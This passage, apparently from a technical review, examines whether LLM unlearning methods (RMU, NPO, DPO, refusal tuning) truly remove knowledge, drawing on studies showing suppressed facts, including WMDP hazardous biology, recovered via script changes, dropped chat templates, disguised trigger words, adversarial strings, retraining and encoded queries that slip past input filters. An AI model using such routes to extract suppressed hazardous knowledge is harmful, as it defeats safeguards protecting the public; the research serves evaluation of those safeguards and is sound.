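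Broad training cut NPO's reverse score from 92% to zero. It also reduced leaks on direct and indirect questions from 28% to 12%, though neither training set contained indirect questions. RMU barely improved. The gains also varied by topic. When the same Llama model unlearned all four topics at once under NPO, reverse questions still recovered 92% of the facts about the Salem witch trials, even though the training had included reverse questions on that topic.

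Even with RMU training at ten times the learning rate, 76% of the Challenger facts could still be recovered from the model with at least one type of question. The model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, fell from 57.7% to 23.5%, slightly below chance.

A very low training loss also didn't guarantee that forgetting had spread to other forms. In one variant of JensUn++, the refusal in the training examples always came straight after the question. The model learned these examples almost perfectly, with a loss below one millionth, but still revealed 48% of the facts in response to at least one type of question. The full method also trains the model to switch to a refusal partway through a correct answer, and with this addition it revealed none.

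### Hindi in two scripts

Changing a question's script alters its appearance much more than paraphrasing it does. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) extends TOFU and a second dataset into a benchmark covering 174 combinations of language and script. The paper's main measure is the likelihood a model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length.

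Hindi usually appears in Devanagari script, but people also write it in Latin letters. Skow and colleagues trained a model to forget facts using romanized questions with answers in Devanagari. One question asks which genre the fictitious author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in. Unlearning reduced the likelihood of the correct answer from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was romanized, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Devanagari.

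They also ran the experiment in the other direction, training in Devanagari and testing in Latin letters. Across 318 facts and 16 training runs, unlearning suppressed answers much more strongly when the test questions used the same script as the training questions. The average difference on a natural-log scale was 6.05 for SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, and 8.26 for RMU, or factors of about 400 and 3,900 in likelihood.

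Factors this large can make the answers look more accessible than they are. If unlearning lowers one likelihood from 0.9 to 0.0001 and another from 0.9 to 0.04, they end up 400 times apart, but both answers have become unlikely. So the averages show that unlearning suppressed answers much more in the trained script, but not that answers in the other script usually stayed as accessible as they did for Kalkidan Abera.

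Like a cipher, romanization replaces characters by a fairly regular rule and leaves the words, their order and their meaning unchanged. The two versions share no letters, so they share few if any tokens. If suppression had depended only on the question's meaning, the change of script would have made little difference.

Enciphered English differs from Hindi written in two scripts in how the model reads it. People write Hindi in both Devanagari and the Latin alphabet online, so a model can learn to read each directly, without converting Devanagari to its romanized form. To understand an enciphered English question, a model usually has to recover the English, which may still trigger the suppression.

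The Kalkidan Abera example also differs from an encoded query because unlearning used the script in which the model was less sure of the answer. The model could still answer in the other script, where it was more sure. With encoded queries, developers unlearn in plain English, which the model reads best, and testers then use a form that it reads less well.

Smaller wording changes had smaller effects. After unlearning, the likelihood of one author's name was 0.827 when the question began "Tell me" and 0.621 when it began "What is". In all three model families, answers were most accessible through questions with a different modal verb. But these questions had an even larger advantage over other wordings before unlearning, so they may just be easier.

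### The same question without its chat template

Suppression sometimes depends on text outside the question. Chat models usually receive each message inside a chat template, fixed markers that show who is speaking. Łucki and colleagues used DPO to train Zephyr-7B to refuse hazardous biology questions, and found that the result depended on whether the template was present. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%.

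| Training | Tested with template | Tested without template |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| With template | 28.7% | 46.8% |
| Without template, first checkpoint | 61.7% | 45.9% |
| Without template, second checkpoint | 38.2% | 26.2% |

The model trained with the template scored close to chance when the template was present. On the same questions and options without the template, it kept more than half of its original accuracy above chance. The two checkpoints trained without the template differ greatly from each other, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain, but all three models lost more accuracy in the setting they were trained in. For their final DPO model, Łucki and colleagues put the template on half of the training examples, and accuracy was about as low with it (30.0%) as without it (27.9%).

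This was refusal training, used as a baseline for unlearning. The result shows that a model can tie suppression to a feature unrelated to the subject, but not that every unlearning method causes this. RMU was trained on documents rather than chats, yet it scored similarly with the template (31.7%) and without it (29.9%), probably because the template leaves the words of the question unchanged.

### When forgetting does spread

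Unlearning can also affect answers to questions quite unlike its training examples. Peleg and colleagues tested ten kinds of altered direct question that had not appeared in training, including French and Spanish translations, scrambled word order, random capitals, role-play and leetspeak. They used three models and five unlearning methods, all trained on the broad set. The altered questions raised the share of facts that at least one question revealed by only 0 to 2 percentage points when the models unlearned the four topics one after another, and by 0 to 5 points when they unlearned all four at once.

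Those increases exclude any fact that an ordinary question had already exposed, so the share of facts that the altered questions exposed on their own is more informative. For Llama, that share fell from 64% before unlearning to between 0% and 10% after the model had unlearned the topics one after another. Forgetting had clearly carried over to most of these unfamiliar forms.

The evidence on leetspeak itself is weaker. The published results combine all ten kinds of question, so they show neither how many facts leetspeak exposed nor how well the original models could read it. The leetspeak was mild, since words in the sample question such as `Ch4llenger` and `p1lot` keep most of their letters. The test also left out RMU, the method whose forgetting had carried over least to indirect questions.

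Forgetting also spread across languages in the largest experiment by Skow and colleagues. They fine-tuned models on TOFU in one language and unlearned part of it in the same language, stopping once they had closed about 95% of the gap between the fine-tuned model and a never-trained control. Then they tested the models in the other languages. They defined residual access as

$$R = \frac{p_{\mathrm{unlearned}} - p_{\mathrm{control}}}{p_{\mathrm{original}} - p_{\mathrm{control}}}$$

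where each p is the average likelihood of the correct answers, and "original" means the fine-tuned model before unlearning. R is 0 if the unlearned model matches the control and 1 if unlearning had no effect. The table shows the percentage removed, which is 100 × (1 − R).

| Method | Question and answer in the training language | Only the question in another language | Both in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
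| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 |
| GradDiff | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 |
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 |

Figures above 100 mean that the correct answer became less likely than it was for the control, so the method overshot.

When only the question changed language, all three methods still removed more than 90% of the access on average. This fits the low leakage that Gupta and colleagues found with translated questions. One likely reason is that the answer still used the same tokens as in training, which unlearning had already made less likely. When the answer changed language too, RMU removed only 63.5% of the access on average, and about three quarters remained in the worst language.

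Encoding only the question is similar to translating only the question, whereas asking for an encoded reply as well is closer to translating both the question and the reply. By analogy, a model may be more likely to output suppressed knowledge if its reply is also encoded, provided it can write the cipher accurately.

Forgetting seems to spread furthest between forms that a model processes in similar ways. Skow and colleagues found that unlearning lowered the likelihood of correct answers most in the languages where fine-tuning had raised it most, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 when only the question changed language. Part of this correlation arises because a likelihood that starts higher can fall further.

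They also tried to predict the spread. Using text the model was meant to retain, they measured how similar the model's activations were for the same content in different languages, and used the results to choose three of six languages to unlearn in. On new TOFU forget sets, this left 7.8% to 27.3% less residual access in the other three languages than the average choice did. Activation similarity therefore has some predictive value, but most of the residual access remained.

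Whether forgetting carries over also depends on how the model learned the facts. When Skow and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same facts in six languages and then unlearned them only in English, the models still gave full answers to 55% of the forget-set questions. The models had been trained on the facts in each language, and unlearning with English examples did not undo all of that training.

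Encodings differ from languages in this respect because little text about any particular author exists in base64, so a model will normally have learned the facts from plain text alone. It must then use the same stored fact to answer an encoded question as a plain one, and it can do so only if unlearning left that fact largely intact.

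## How unlearning triggered by keywords responds to disguised text

RMU suppresses knowledge once certain words appear in a text, and it edits only a few early layers of the model. An encoded question might therefore avoid this suppression if the model works out the hidden words in later layers. This is still a prediction, based on experiments with simpler disguises such as split words and inserted symbols.

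### Where RMU acts

RMU's loss, given in the first section, pulls activations on forget-set text towards a vector, c times u, that stays fixed throughout training. Li and colleagues draw each entry of u at random between 0 and 1 and scale u to length 1, so c sets the length of the target. An earlier version pushed activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's knowledge, but further tests showed that it worked by making the activations larger, whatever their direction. They attribute this to later layers having difficulty processing such large activations.

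They computed the loss at one layer and updated only that layer and the two before it. In Zephyr-7B, which has 32 layers, counted from 0, they edited layers 5, 6 and 7. Within these layers they changed only the MLPs, which process each token separately, and not the attention parts, which let a token draw on the tokens before it. In the larger Yi-34B they computed the loss at layer 15.

RMU therefore leaves layers 8 to 31 of Zephyr unchanged. Łucki and colleagues could read the correct answers to WMDP questions from the activations of Zephyr before unlearning at layer 19, well after the last edited layer. RMU seems to disturb the input to recall and leave much of the recall process intact. Cancelling RMU's shift at only the three edited layers restored all the lost accuracy, and cancelling it at layer 7 alone brought accuracy to 56.7%. Li and colleagues had already written that a method confined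 to three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

The suppression covers much more than hazardous facts. In Li and colleagues' tests, RMU lowered Zephyr's overall MMLU accuracy by only one point, but accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on the virology questions, about chance level, and by five points on college biology. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, so the training included little that would help the model distinguish dangerous virology from ordinary virology.

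### One word fragment sets it off

Łucki and colleagues compared the activations of all the tokens in one multiple-choice question. At layer 7 of the RMU model, the activations of the first 22 tokens were clearly different from those that followed. From token 23, "vir", the start of "virulence", the activations of nearly all tokens pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.8, including those of everyday words such as "from" and "to". The original model showed no such break. They compare the effect to a step function that switches on at the trigger and stays on.

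That detailed picture comes from a single question. They also found that a straight line could almost separate activations on many WMDP questions from activations on Wikipedia text.

The loss may explain why unlearning also affects everyday words. Its forget term applies to every token of a forget-set document, including "from" and "to", while its retain term keeps the activations of the same words stable in Wikipedia text. The model can satisfy both terms only if a word's activations depend on what came before it. An edited MLP in layer 5 could mark the trigger word, and attention in layers 6 and 7 could pass that mark to later tokens. This mechanism is an inference, since nobody has traced it step by step.

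The model's own output can also trigger the suppression or make it worse. When Łucki and colleagues asked the RMU model how to protect oneself from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelled "sanitizer", produced meaningless phrases and ended by repeating fragments. Questions that mentioned viruses or pathogens had the same effect. The researchers hypothesize that each related word the model writes adds to the disruption, which makes the next words worse.

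Once the disruption had begun, the model continued with gibberish even when Łucki and colleagues supplied the opening of a correct answer, at various lengths. The same technique had recovered the name of the TOFU author born in Kuwait City.

Persistence also helps explain why Li and colleagues' automated search for adversarial strings failed on RMU while Łucki and colleagues' later search succeeded. Li and colleagues placed the string after the question. This kind of language model reads from left to right, so text at the end of a prompt cannot change the activations of earlier tokens, and by then the trigger had already acted. Łucki and colleagues placed their string before the question to stop the model from recognising the subject.

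The length of the answer therefore matters in an encoded test. An RMU model might produce a two-word answer, such as "historical fiction", before the disruption builds up, but fail to write a paragraph about the same author.

### Split words, inserted symbols and a scrambled question

Łucki and colleagues tried simple ways to avoid the trigger, such as paraphrasing questions without the keywords, translating them into less common languages, adding examples to the prompt and changing the chat template. None of these made the model much more responsive.

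They then disturbed the spelling, in some tests by forcing the model to read each character as a separate token and in others by inserting symbols at regular intervals. They used 13 kinds of disturbance and six spacings. In conversation the RMU model seemed to discuss the unlearned subject more readily, but its accuracy on WMDP barely changed.

Fluent answers from RMU models are a poor sign of recovered knowledge. When Łucki and colleagues used their search to find strings that restored fluent conversation, the answers were often wrong and overconfident. If encoding a question turns gibberish into clear sentences, the suppression has weakened, but a tester still has to check the facts.

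Similar disturbances worked far better when Łucki and colleagues placed them where the trigger was active. The RMU model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions then came within 2.2 percentage points of the base model's on the same disturbed text. This gap does not include any accuracy that both models lost because the text was harder to read. Finding the right places required access to the model's activations, which someone using a chat service would not have.

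The altered questions also raised the accuracy of another RMU model, a version of Mixtral-8x7B, by up to 29%. Models unlearned with NPO and DPO revealed more in response to the altered questions too, although Łucki and colleagues had designed the alterations against RMU. Disguising the input can therefore weaken suppression in methods that have no single target vector.

The 2.2-point gap may overstate the recovery, because a multiple-choice test requires only a letter, and a model that picks the right option may still have trouble writing the answer out. Łucki and colleagues also took 50-token continuations that the base model had written for the plain questions and measured the RMU model's perplexity on them, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The RMU model's perplexity was about 1,600 times the base model's after a plain question and about 16 times the base model's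 after a disturbed one. Some of the remaining difference may arise because the continuations were written for the undisturbed questions.

The contrast between regular and targeted disturbances makes sense if one surviving trigger is enough. Suppose a prompt contains k trigger words, and a disguise hides each from the suppression with probability q, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{no suppression}) = q^{\,k}$$

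If q, the chance that a disguise hides any one trigger word, is 80% and independent for each word, a prompt with one trigger word avoids triggering the unlearning 80% of the time, but a prompt with ten does so only 11% of the time. WMDP's questions and options often contain many technical terms. The question about Carmen Montenegro's genre contains one name, so a disguise that fails on WMDP might still work on that question.

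A cipher changes every word by the same rule, so it would tend to hide all the triggers or none, and the formula would be too pessimistic. But splitting the whole text into characters also changes every word, and it did not help. One likely reason is that models rebuild split words in their early layers, as Yang and colleagues found. If Zephyr rebuilds "virulence" by layer 7, RMU can still react to it. Splitting the text may also have hidden some triggers but made the questions harder to read, so that the two effects cancelled out.

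Łucki and colleagues tried one disguise closer to an encoding. They considered cutting a question into numbered pieces, shuffling them and asking the model to restore the order before answering, so that the early layers might not recognise the subject. Zephyr-7B was not skilled enough for this task, so the approach did not test the suppression. They give no success rates, but the attempt is direct evidence that a model's ability limits tests of this kind.

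### Forget-set words as backdoor triggers

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave whenever a particular trigger appears. An attacker can plant one by adding poisoned training examples, which pair the trigger with a wrong label. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* argues that unlearning accidentally creates a backdoor. The forget set acts as the poisoned data, its words become the triggers, and in RMU the random vector is the wrong label.

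In the formal version, z stands for the activations on a text and z with the subscript "ref" for those of a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning. T is the function that inserts a trigger, and Ω is the function that assigns the wrong label. The model f learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{forget}}\left[\ell\big(f(T(z)),\,\Omega(z_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\right] + \alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{retain}}\left[\ell\big(f(z),\,z_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\right]$$

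where ℓ measures the distance between the output and its target, and the two α's are weights. If training succeeds, the model behaves like this:

$$f(z) = z_{\mathrm{ref}} \ \text{ on retain text}, \qquad f(T(z)) = \Omega(z_{\mathrm{ref}}) \ \text{ on forget text}$$

An attacker would have to design T, but in unlearning T changes nothing because forget-set text already contains triggers. For RMU, Ω replaces the activations with c times u, so the formula becomes RMU's loss in different notation.

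The idea behind the notation still needs to be tested. If forget-set words are triggers, they should also disrupt questions unrelated to the forget set. The researchers replaced one wrong option in each of a set of MMLU questions with a virus name that is common in WMDP's forget set. The correct option stayed in place, so the questions should have become slightly easier, and the base model did improve a little.

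The table gives accuracy in percent for Zephyr-7B, with and without a proposed fix called Random Noise Augmentation (RNA). KL and MSE both measure how far the model's outputs on the retain set have moved. The WMDP figures are averages of the biology and cybersecurity scores.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU with virus name | MMLU with virus name, after RNA | WMDP | WMDP after RNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
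| No unlearning | 58.4 | 59.8 | – | 54.4 | – |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 28.2 | 29.8 |
| NPO with KL | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 | 27.2 | 27.7 |
| NPO with MSE | 56.2 | 43.2 | 46.3 | 26.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO with KL | 53.7 | 40.8 | 47.1 | 27.1 | 28.2 |
| DPO with MSE | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 | 25.9 | 29.2 |

A single irrelevant name lowered RMU's score by almost ten points. The NPO and DPO models lost even more, and two of them fell close to chance. Sensitivity to keywords is therefore not unique to RMU, although it first showed up in RMU's activations.

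The results also show that "step function" describes RMU's activations better than its final accuracy. The RMU model scored 47.3% with the virus name, but it would have scored about 25% if one trigger word shut down everything. Its accuracy fell with longer phrases from the forget set, from 52.7% at length two to 48.3% at length four, 44.6% at length eight and 41.8% at length sixteen. Later layers can perhaps still use the undisturbed activations of the words before the trigger, and a longer phrase has more chances to contain a strong trigger.

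This experiment does not show that the forgotten facts are still in the model, because a model that had lost them could react to the virus name in the same way. The evidence that they survive comes from recovery experiments such as those of Łucki and colleagues.

RNA changes only how the model trains on retain-set text. The targets for this text come from the frozen copy of the model, and RNA adds a little random noise to that copy's activations at one layer. The unlearned model learns to give much the same output when its activations shift slightly, so a stray forget-set word does less harm. In the table, RNA recovered between 3 and 31 points on the questions with the virus name.

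The theoretical support for RNA is weaker than these results. The theory estimates the probability that RNA completely cancels the effect of a forget-set word, not counting partial protection. This probability rises with the amount of noise but never exceeds one half. For RMU with longer phrases, accuracy was also 0.4 to 1.8 points lower with RNA than without it.

RNA does little to strengthen forgetting because it leaves the forget term unchanged, so the model learns the same association between forget-set text and the wrong label. WMDP scores rose slightly with RNA in all five rows of the table. When retrained on forget-set examples, unlearned models with RNA regained the lost knowledge faster than those without it. Other attacks gave mixed results. On biology questions, cancelling the shift in activations brought the RMU model to 64.0% without RNA and 59.4% with it, but an adversarial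 search reached 30.9% without RNA and 42.8% with it. A developer who adopted RNA would get a model that handles ordinary questions better, but would have no good reason to expect it to be more resistant to encoded ones.

### What this predicts for ciphers and base64

The following predictions are inferences from how RMU works, and none of the experiments described so far tests them. Each layer of the network passes its results up to the next, and attention lets a token use what the layer below computed for earlier tokens. If a model decodes a name at layer 20, layers 21 and above can use it, but layer 7 can use it only if the model writes the name out and then reads it as input.

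For Zephyr's edited layers, this gives four cases:

| Where the model decodes the name | Does RMU react? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| By layer 7 | Probably | Suppressed, like the plain question |
| Soon after layer 7 | Probably not | Later layers can recall the fact |
| In the last layers | Probably not | Too few layers remain to recall the fact |
| In writing | Yes, once the name appears | Disruption from the name onwards |

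A model that decodes a cipher late may have too few layers left to answer the question. On plain questions, Zephyr's correct answers became readable at layer 19, after the earlier layers had identified the subject. A model that needed 20 layers to decode a cipher would have only 12 left for everything else. The cipher would not have triggered RMU, but the model might still be unable to answer, and the test would wrongly suggest that the fact was gone.

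Leetspeak probably belongs in the first row of the table. If models repair it as early as they do split words, "C4rm3n" may already be represented much like "Carmen" by layer 7. Base64 and letter ciphers give the early layers much less to recognise. Nobody has established at which layer a general-purpose model decodes them, so they could belong in either of the next two rows.

A model that has to write out its decoding of a cipher falls into the last row. It would start transcribing "What genre does Carmen Montenegro write in?" normally, but the text would begin to go wrong soon after the name. If the base model transcribes the question correctly and the RMU model breaks down at the forgotten name, the failure comes from suppression rather than poor decoding.

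If the model replies in plain text, forget-set words in its own reply can also trigger the suppression, as happened with the advice about bacteria. A reply in cipher might avoid this if the model can write it accurately.

The evidence from translation is mixed. Łucki and colleagues got no clear benefit from translating their prompts, and in Skow and colleagues' tests most of RMU's suppression survived when only the question changed language. But a translated question often leaves names unchanged, and those names may trigger the suppression. Much less of it survived in the Hindi experiment, where the change of script also altered the names, and with the indirect Challenger questions, which left the name out. A cipher is more like these last two cases than like translation, because it leaves no name in its usual form.

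A fair test would need an RMU model that can read the encoding without writing out the decoded text. Zephyr-7B would probably fail at base64 even without RMU, because models of that size decode it poorly. A tester with access to the weights would not need the model to answer. They could run the encoded question and check whether the activations at the last edited layer suddenly become alike, as they did after "vir". If they do, the question has triggered RMU despite the encoding.

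Developers could try applying RMU to deeper layers to handle text that the model decodes late. Earlier work found that deeper layers need a larger c for effective unlearning, and *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* found that a larger c makes the model more likely to fail on ordinary questions that contain forget-set words. Covering more encoded questions this way would therefore probably make the model less reliable in normal use.

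### Refusal tuning, NPO and filters

Other methods suppress knowledge at different points, so the same encoded question could affect them differently. The table lists the possible effects for a model that can decode the question. These are also inferences, based on each method's mechanism.

| Method | Encoded question, plain answer | Encoded question and answer | Plain question written out first |
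|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | May leak if decoding comes after the edited layers | More likely to leak | Suppression returns |
| Refusal tuning | May leak if the prompt no longer resembles the training questions | Similar, or more likely to leak | Refusal may return |
| NPO | Mostly suppressed | More likely to leak | Mostly suppressed |
| Filter on the input | Leaks if the filter cannot read the encoding | The same | Leaks unless a filter also checks the output |

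Refusal tuning seems to act across many layers. When Łucki and colleagues cancelled the shift introduced by DPO at one layer at a time, accuracy reached at most about 38%, at layer 15. Cancelling it at every layer raised accuracy to 50.7%. Some of the suppression may therefore happen after the model has decoded the question, in which case late decoding would be less effective at avoiding suppression than with RMU. They also found that the DPO model's inner layers kept more of the answer than its output showed. Using the logit lens, they could read the right option 48.2% of the time at the best layer, compared with 27.9% in the output.

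Whether a decoded question triggers a refusal then depends on how closely it resembles the training examples. *Jailbroken* describes mismatched generalization, which gives reason to expect that some decoded questions won't trigger one. If the model writes out the plain question, the familiar wording returns, but in the middle of the model's own reply, whereas in the training examples the refusal comes right after a user's question. The chat-template results show that such a change in context can matter, so refusals may return less reliably than RMU's disruption would.

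The translation results suggest that NPO will suppress a plain answer more than an enciphered one, because only the plain answer uses tokens that NPO has made unlikely. The virus-name experiment showed that NPO models also react to forget-set words in the prompt, so encoding the question could remove part of the suppression even when the answer stays plain.

NPO was also harder to reverse. The table compares recovery methods on WMDP's biology questions in Łucki and colleagues' experiments, where the base model scored 64.4%:

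| Recovery method | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Cancelling the shift in activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Adversarial search | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Removing the weights most involved in suppression | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Retraining on five forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |

Łucki and colleagues take this as a sign that NPO unlearns more deeply, though NPO also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, compared with one for RMU. However, NPO had not removed the knowledge. Retraining on 1,000 retain-set examples, which do not cover the hazardous facts, fully restored accuracy for all three methods. An encoded question does not change the weights, so it may fail to recover knowledge that retraining can restore. Low recovery from an NPO model would therefore be weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

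Input filters are probably the most vulnerable to encoding. Embedding-Corrupted Prompts uses RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than the one it protects, as its detector. If the large model can decode base64 and the small one cannot, a question in base64 gets past the filter. Łucki and colleagues examined the system's code and found one detector that classifies single tokens and another that classifies whole prompts. They expect that splitting words into characters would easily evade the token detector and that the prompt detector would be somewhat harder to evade, but they tested neither.

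## Spelled-out answers, option labels, code and structured data

Gradient ascent and NPO suppress knowledge by making the tokens of an answer less likely. To unlearn that Stephen King was born in 1947, they lower the probability of "1947" after text about his birth. But a model can also write the year as the separate digits 1, 9, 4 and 7, or answer a multiple-choice question with the right option's label, such as "A". Unlearning may never have made these tokens less likely.

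### Why other tokens can stay likely

After reading a text x, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a token v is

$$\pi_\theta(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,h(x)\cdot w_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{\,h(x)\cdot w_u}}$$

where h(x) is the model's final activation vector, w with the subscript v is a vector that the model stores for the token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Unlearning can lower the probability of "1947" by changing that token's own vector, which does nothing to stop the digit "1". It can also change h(x), or the earlier computations that produce it, and this may affect other ways of giving the answer.

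Suppose a model gives "1947" a probability of 90%, the single digit "1" 2%, and all other tokens together 8%. If unlearning lowers only the score of "1947" until its probability is 1%, the probabilities of the other tokens grow in proportion to fill the remaining 99%. The digit "1", which is the first step of the spelled-out answer, rises to about 20% and becomes ten times as likely. The example is extreme, since unlearning normally changes weights throughout the model. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025) suggests that methods which only suppress the scores of the target tokens may get stuck during training in a local optimum, a solution that small changes can't improve although better ones exist.

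Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal View Training*, offer a simple model of how far an update carries over from one form to another. They split the gradient for a fact into a content direction a, which all forms of the question share, and a surface direction e, which depends on the wording. If training uses only one form and the two directions are at right angles, another form receives this share of the change:

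$$\text{share} = \frac{\|a\|^2 + \rho\,\|e\|^2}{\|a\|^2 + \|e\|^2}$$

Here ρ is the fraction of the surface direction that the new form keeps. If the surface and content directions are equally long and a paraphrase keeps half of the surface direction, 75% of the change carries over. If it keeps none, 50% carries over, or 10% if the surface direction is also three times as long as the content direction. Kulshreshtha and colleagues developed the model for different forms of question, so applying it to answers is an inference. Separate digits or an option label plausibly keep very little of the surface direction for "1947".

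A word such as "author" is a better example than the year 1947, since it is usually one token and becomes six when a model writes it letter by letter. Some tokenizers already split every number into single digits, so writing 1947 digit by digit changes little for models that use them.

### Four ways to ask about a famous person

Ye and colleagues built a benchmark, ORT, to measure this effect, which is part of what they call form-dependent bias. It covers 200 famous people and has four kinds of test: plain questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, questions the model answers one character at a time, and multiple-choice questions it answers with a label. The spelled-out answers cover the same facts as the plain questions, and the multiple-choice questions cover the same facts as the fill-in-the-blank sentences, so only the format differs within each pair.

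The experiments covered Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with four unlearning methods. Gradient ascent and NPO trained on running text about each person, while refusal tuning and DPO trained on question-answer pairs. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the whole correct answer. The table shows the percentage by which unlearning lowered this probability, with the figure for the retain set in brackets.

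| Model and method | Plain question | Spelled out | Blank | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, gradient ascent | 42 (8) | 15 (4) | 49 (21) | 20 (8) |
| Llama 3, NPO | 47 (6) | 17 (5) | 53 (21) | 20 (7) |
| Llama 3, refusal tuning | 58 (48) | 19 (14) | 34 (29) | 6 (5) |
| Llama 3, DPO | 49 (33) | 12 (6) | 27 (20) | 4 (1) |
| Mistral, gradient ascent | 42 (16) | 55 (42) | 41 (16) | 3 (1) |
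| Mistral, NPO | 53 (27) | 80 (72) | 55 (32) | 4 (1) |
| Mistral, refusal tuning | 33 (13) | rose 3 (rose 7) | 24 (35) | 11 (12) |
| Mistral, DPO | 36 (16) | 51 (45) | 38 (29) | 11 (11) |

On Llama 3, gradient ascent lowered the probability of the right answer from 46.1% to 26.5% for plain questions, but only from 42.5% to 36.3% when the model had to spell the answer. Before unlearning, Llama 3 was nearly as good at spelling answers as at giving them normally, so the difficulty of spelling does not explain the difference.

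The probability of a spelled-out answer is the product of the probabilities of its letters, so small changes per letter compound. If unlearning had made each letter of a six-letter word 10% less likely, the probability of the whole word would have fallen by 47%. The 15% fall corresponds to less than 3% per letter, so unlearning hardly changed the letters' probabilities. In the model above, which uses logarithms of probabilities, roughly 29% of the change carried over from plain to spelled-out answers. This estimate is rough because it comes from averages over many questions.

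Multiple-choice results need to be corrected for guessing. If each question has four options, the right label gets 25% by chance. Gradient ascent lowered the right label's probability on Llama 3 from 71.5% to 57.2%, a fall of 31% in the part above chance, compared with 49% for the blanks. Guessing therefore accounts for only part of the gap between the two formats. For refusal tuning, the corrected fall is 9%, compared with 34% for the blanks.

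Refusal tuning mostly taught Llama 3 to refuse a certain kind of question, whoever it was about. The model's score on plain questions about people it was meant to forget had the largest fall, at 58%, but its score on people it was meant to remember also fell by 48%, so only about ten points were specific to the forget set. Ye and colleagues also saw it refuse questions unrelated to the people it had unlearned. Refusal tuning and DPO clearly lowered scores on TriviaQA, where the model answers in its own words, but had little effect on MMLU and TruthfulQA, two general multiple-choice tests.

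None of the four methods worked very well, even in the format closest to its training examples. After NPO, Llama 3 still assigned a probability of 24.5% to the right answer to a plain question, so ORT compares degrees of partial forgetting. ORT has no control model that was never trained on the facts, and some answers, such as "author" for a famous writer, are easy to guess. But both problems affect all four formats, so they don't explain why the same facts became so much less accessible in one format than in another.

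### A false success on Mistral

On Mistral, the results for spelled-out answers seem to contradict those for Llama 3. NPO lowered the probability of these answers by 80%, more than for any other format, and gradient ascent lowered it by 55%. Judging by the forget set alone, both methods seem to have affected much more than the tokens they trained on.

Results on the retain set suggest instead that unlearning damaged Mistral's general ability to spell out answers. Spelled-out answers about other people also fell, by 72% under NPO and 42% under gradient ascent. Only 8 points of the drop under NPO and 13 under gradient ascent were specific to the forgotten people. The skill may have been easier to damage because it was already weak before unlearning, when Mistral gave the right spelled-out answer a probability of 27%, compared with 64% for the same answer in normal form.

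Multiple-choice answers, which require only one familiar token, did not collapse in this way on Mistral. Gradient ascent and NPO lowered the probability of the right label by only 3% to 4% on the forget set and about 1% on the retain set. So although the two methods cut the probability of the fill-in-the-blank answers by 41% and 55%, the model could still pick out the same facts from a list about as well as before.

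### What option labels can show

Unlike a plain question, a multiple-choice question is answered with a label, such as "A", that unlearning has not targeted. The prompt also contains the right answer, so the model only has to recognize it. Unlearning could not simply make "A" unlikely, because "A" is the right reply to many questions the model should still answer.

Experiments on WMDP confirm that a model trained to refuse plain questions can still choose the correct option label. In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) trained Zephyr-7B to refuse 200 biology questions. Its accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions was 63.7% before the training and 64.8% after. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) call the same pattern "masked knowledge". Their refusal-tuned model often said it did not know, but still did well when it could choose from a list. They think this training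 tends to link particular trigger patterns to the words "I don't know" and teaches the model little about the subject.

That does not always happen. Łucki and colleagues' DPO model also learned to prefer refusals, but scored close to chance on the same questions. RMU models also score close to chance, as expected of a method that acts while the model reads the question. ORT did not include RMU, so its results show the weakness of methods that target the answer or a habit of refusing, and may not hold for methods that target the subject of the question.

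A label can also make a model look more or less knowledgeable than it is. Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, "I don't know", to the questions about forgotten facts. Several models unlearned with gradient-ascent methods chose it very often because of its position, not because they recognised what they had forgotten. They still chose it when the researchers replaced its text with "I like the weather in California" and left it in the same place, but the rate dropped towards chance when the position varied at random. A model that chooses by position can score near chance on multiple choice whatever facts its weights still hold.

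### Answers in base64 or a cipher

No published test appears to have required unlearned models to answer in base64 or a cipher. Ye and colleagues measured answers in plain letters and option labels, so any claim about encoded answers is an inference from those results.

In base64, Carmen Montenegro's genre, "Historical Fiction", becomes `SGlzdG9yaWNhbCBGaWN0aW9u`. Unlearning on plain text should not directly make the tokens of this string, or of an enciphered version, less likely. Suppression tied to particular tokens should affect an encoded answer no more than a spelled-out one, which at least has the same letters as the plain answer.

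The model still has to arrive at the answer before it can encode it. When Fang and Marks trained a model to reason in rot-13, its later layers contained the English words that it then wrote in cipher. An unlearned model may work in the same way, and the outcome then depends on where the suppression acts:

| Where unlearning acts | Plain answer | Encoded answer |
|---|---|---|
| On the output scores of the answer's tokens | Suppressed | Probably available |
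| On the layers where the plain word forms | Suppressed | Suppressed too |
| On the way the model reads the question | Suppressed | Suppressed, unless the question is also in disguise |

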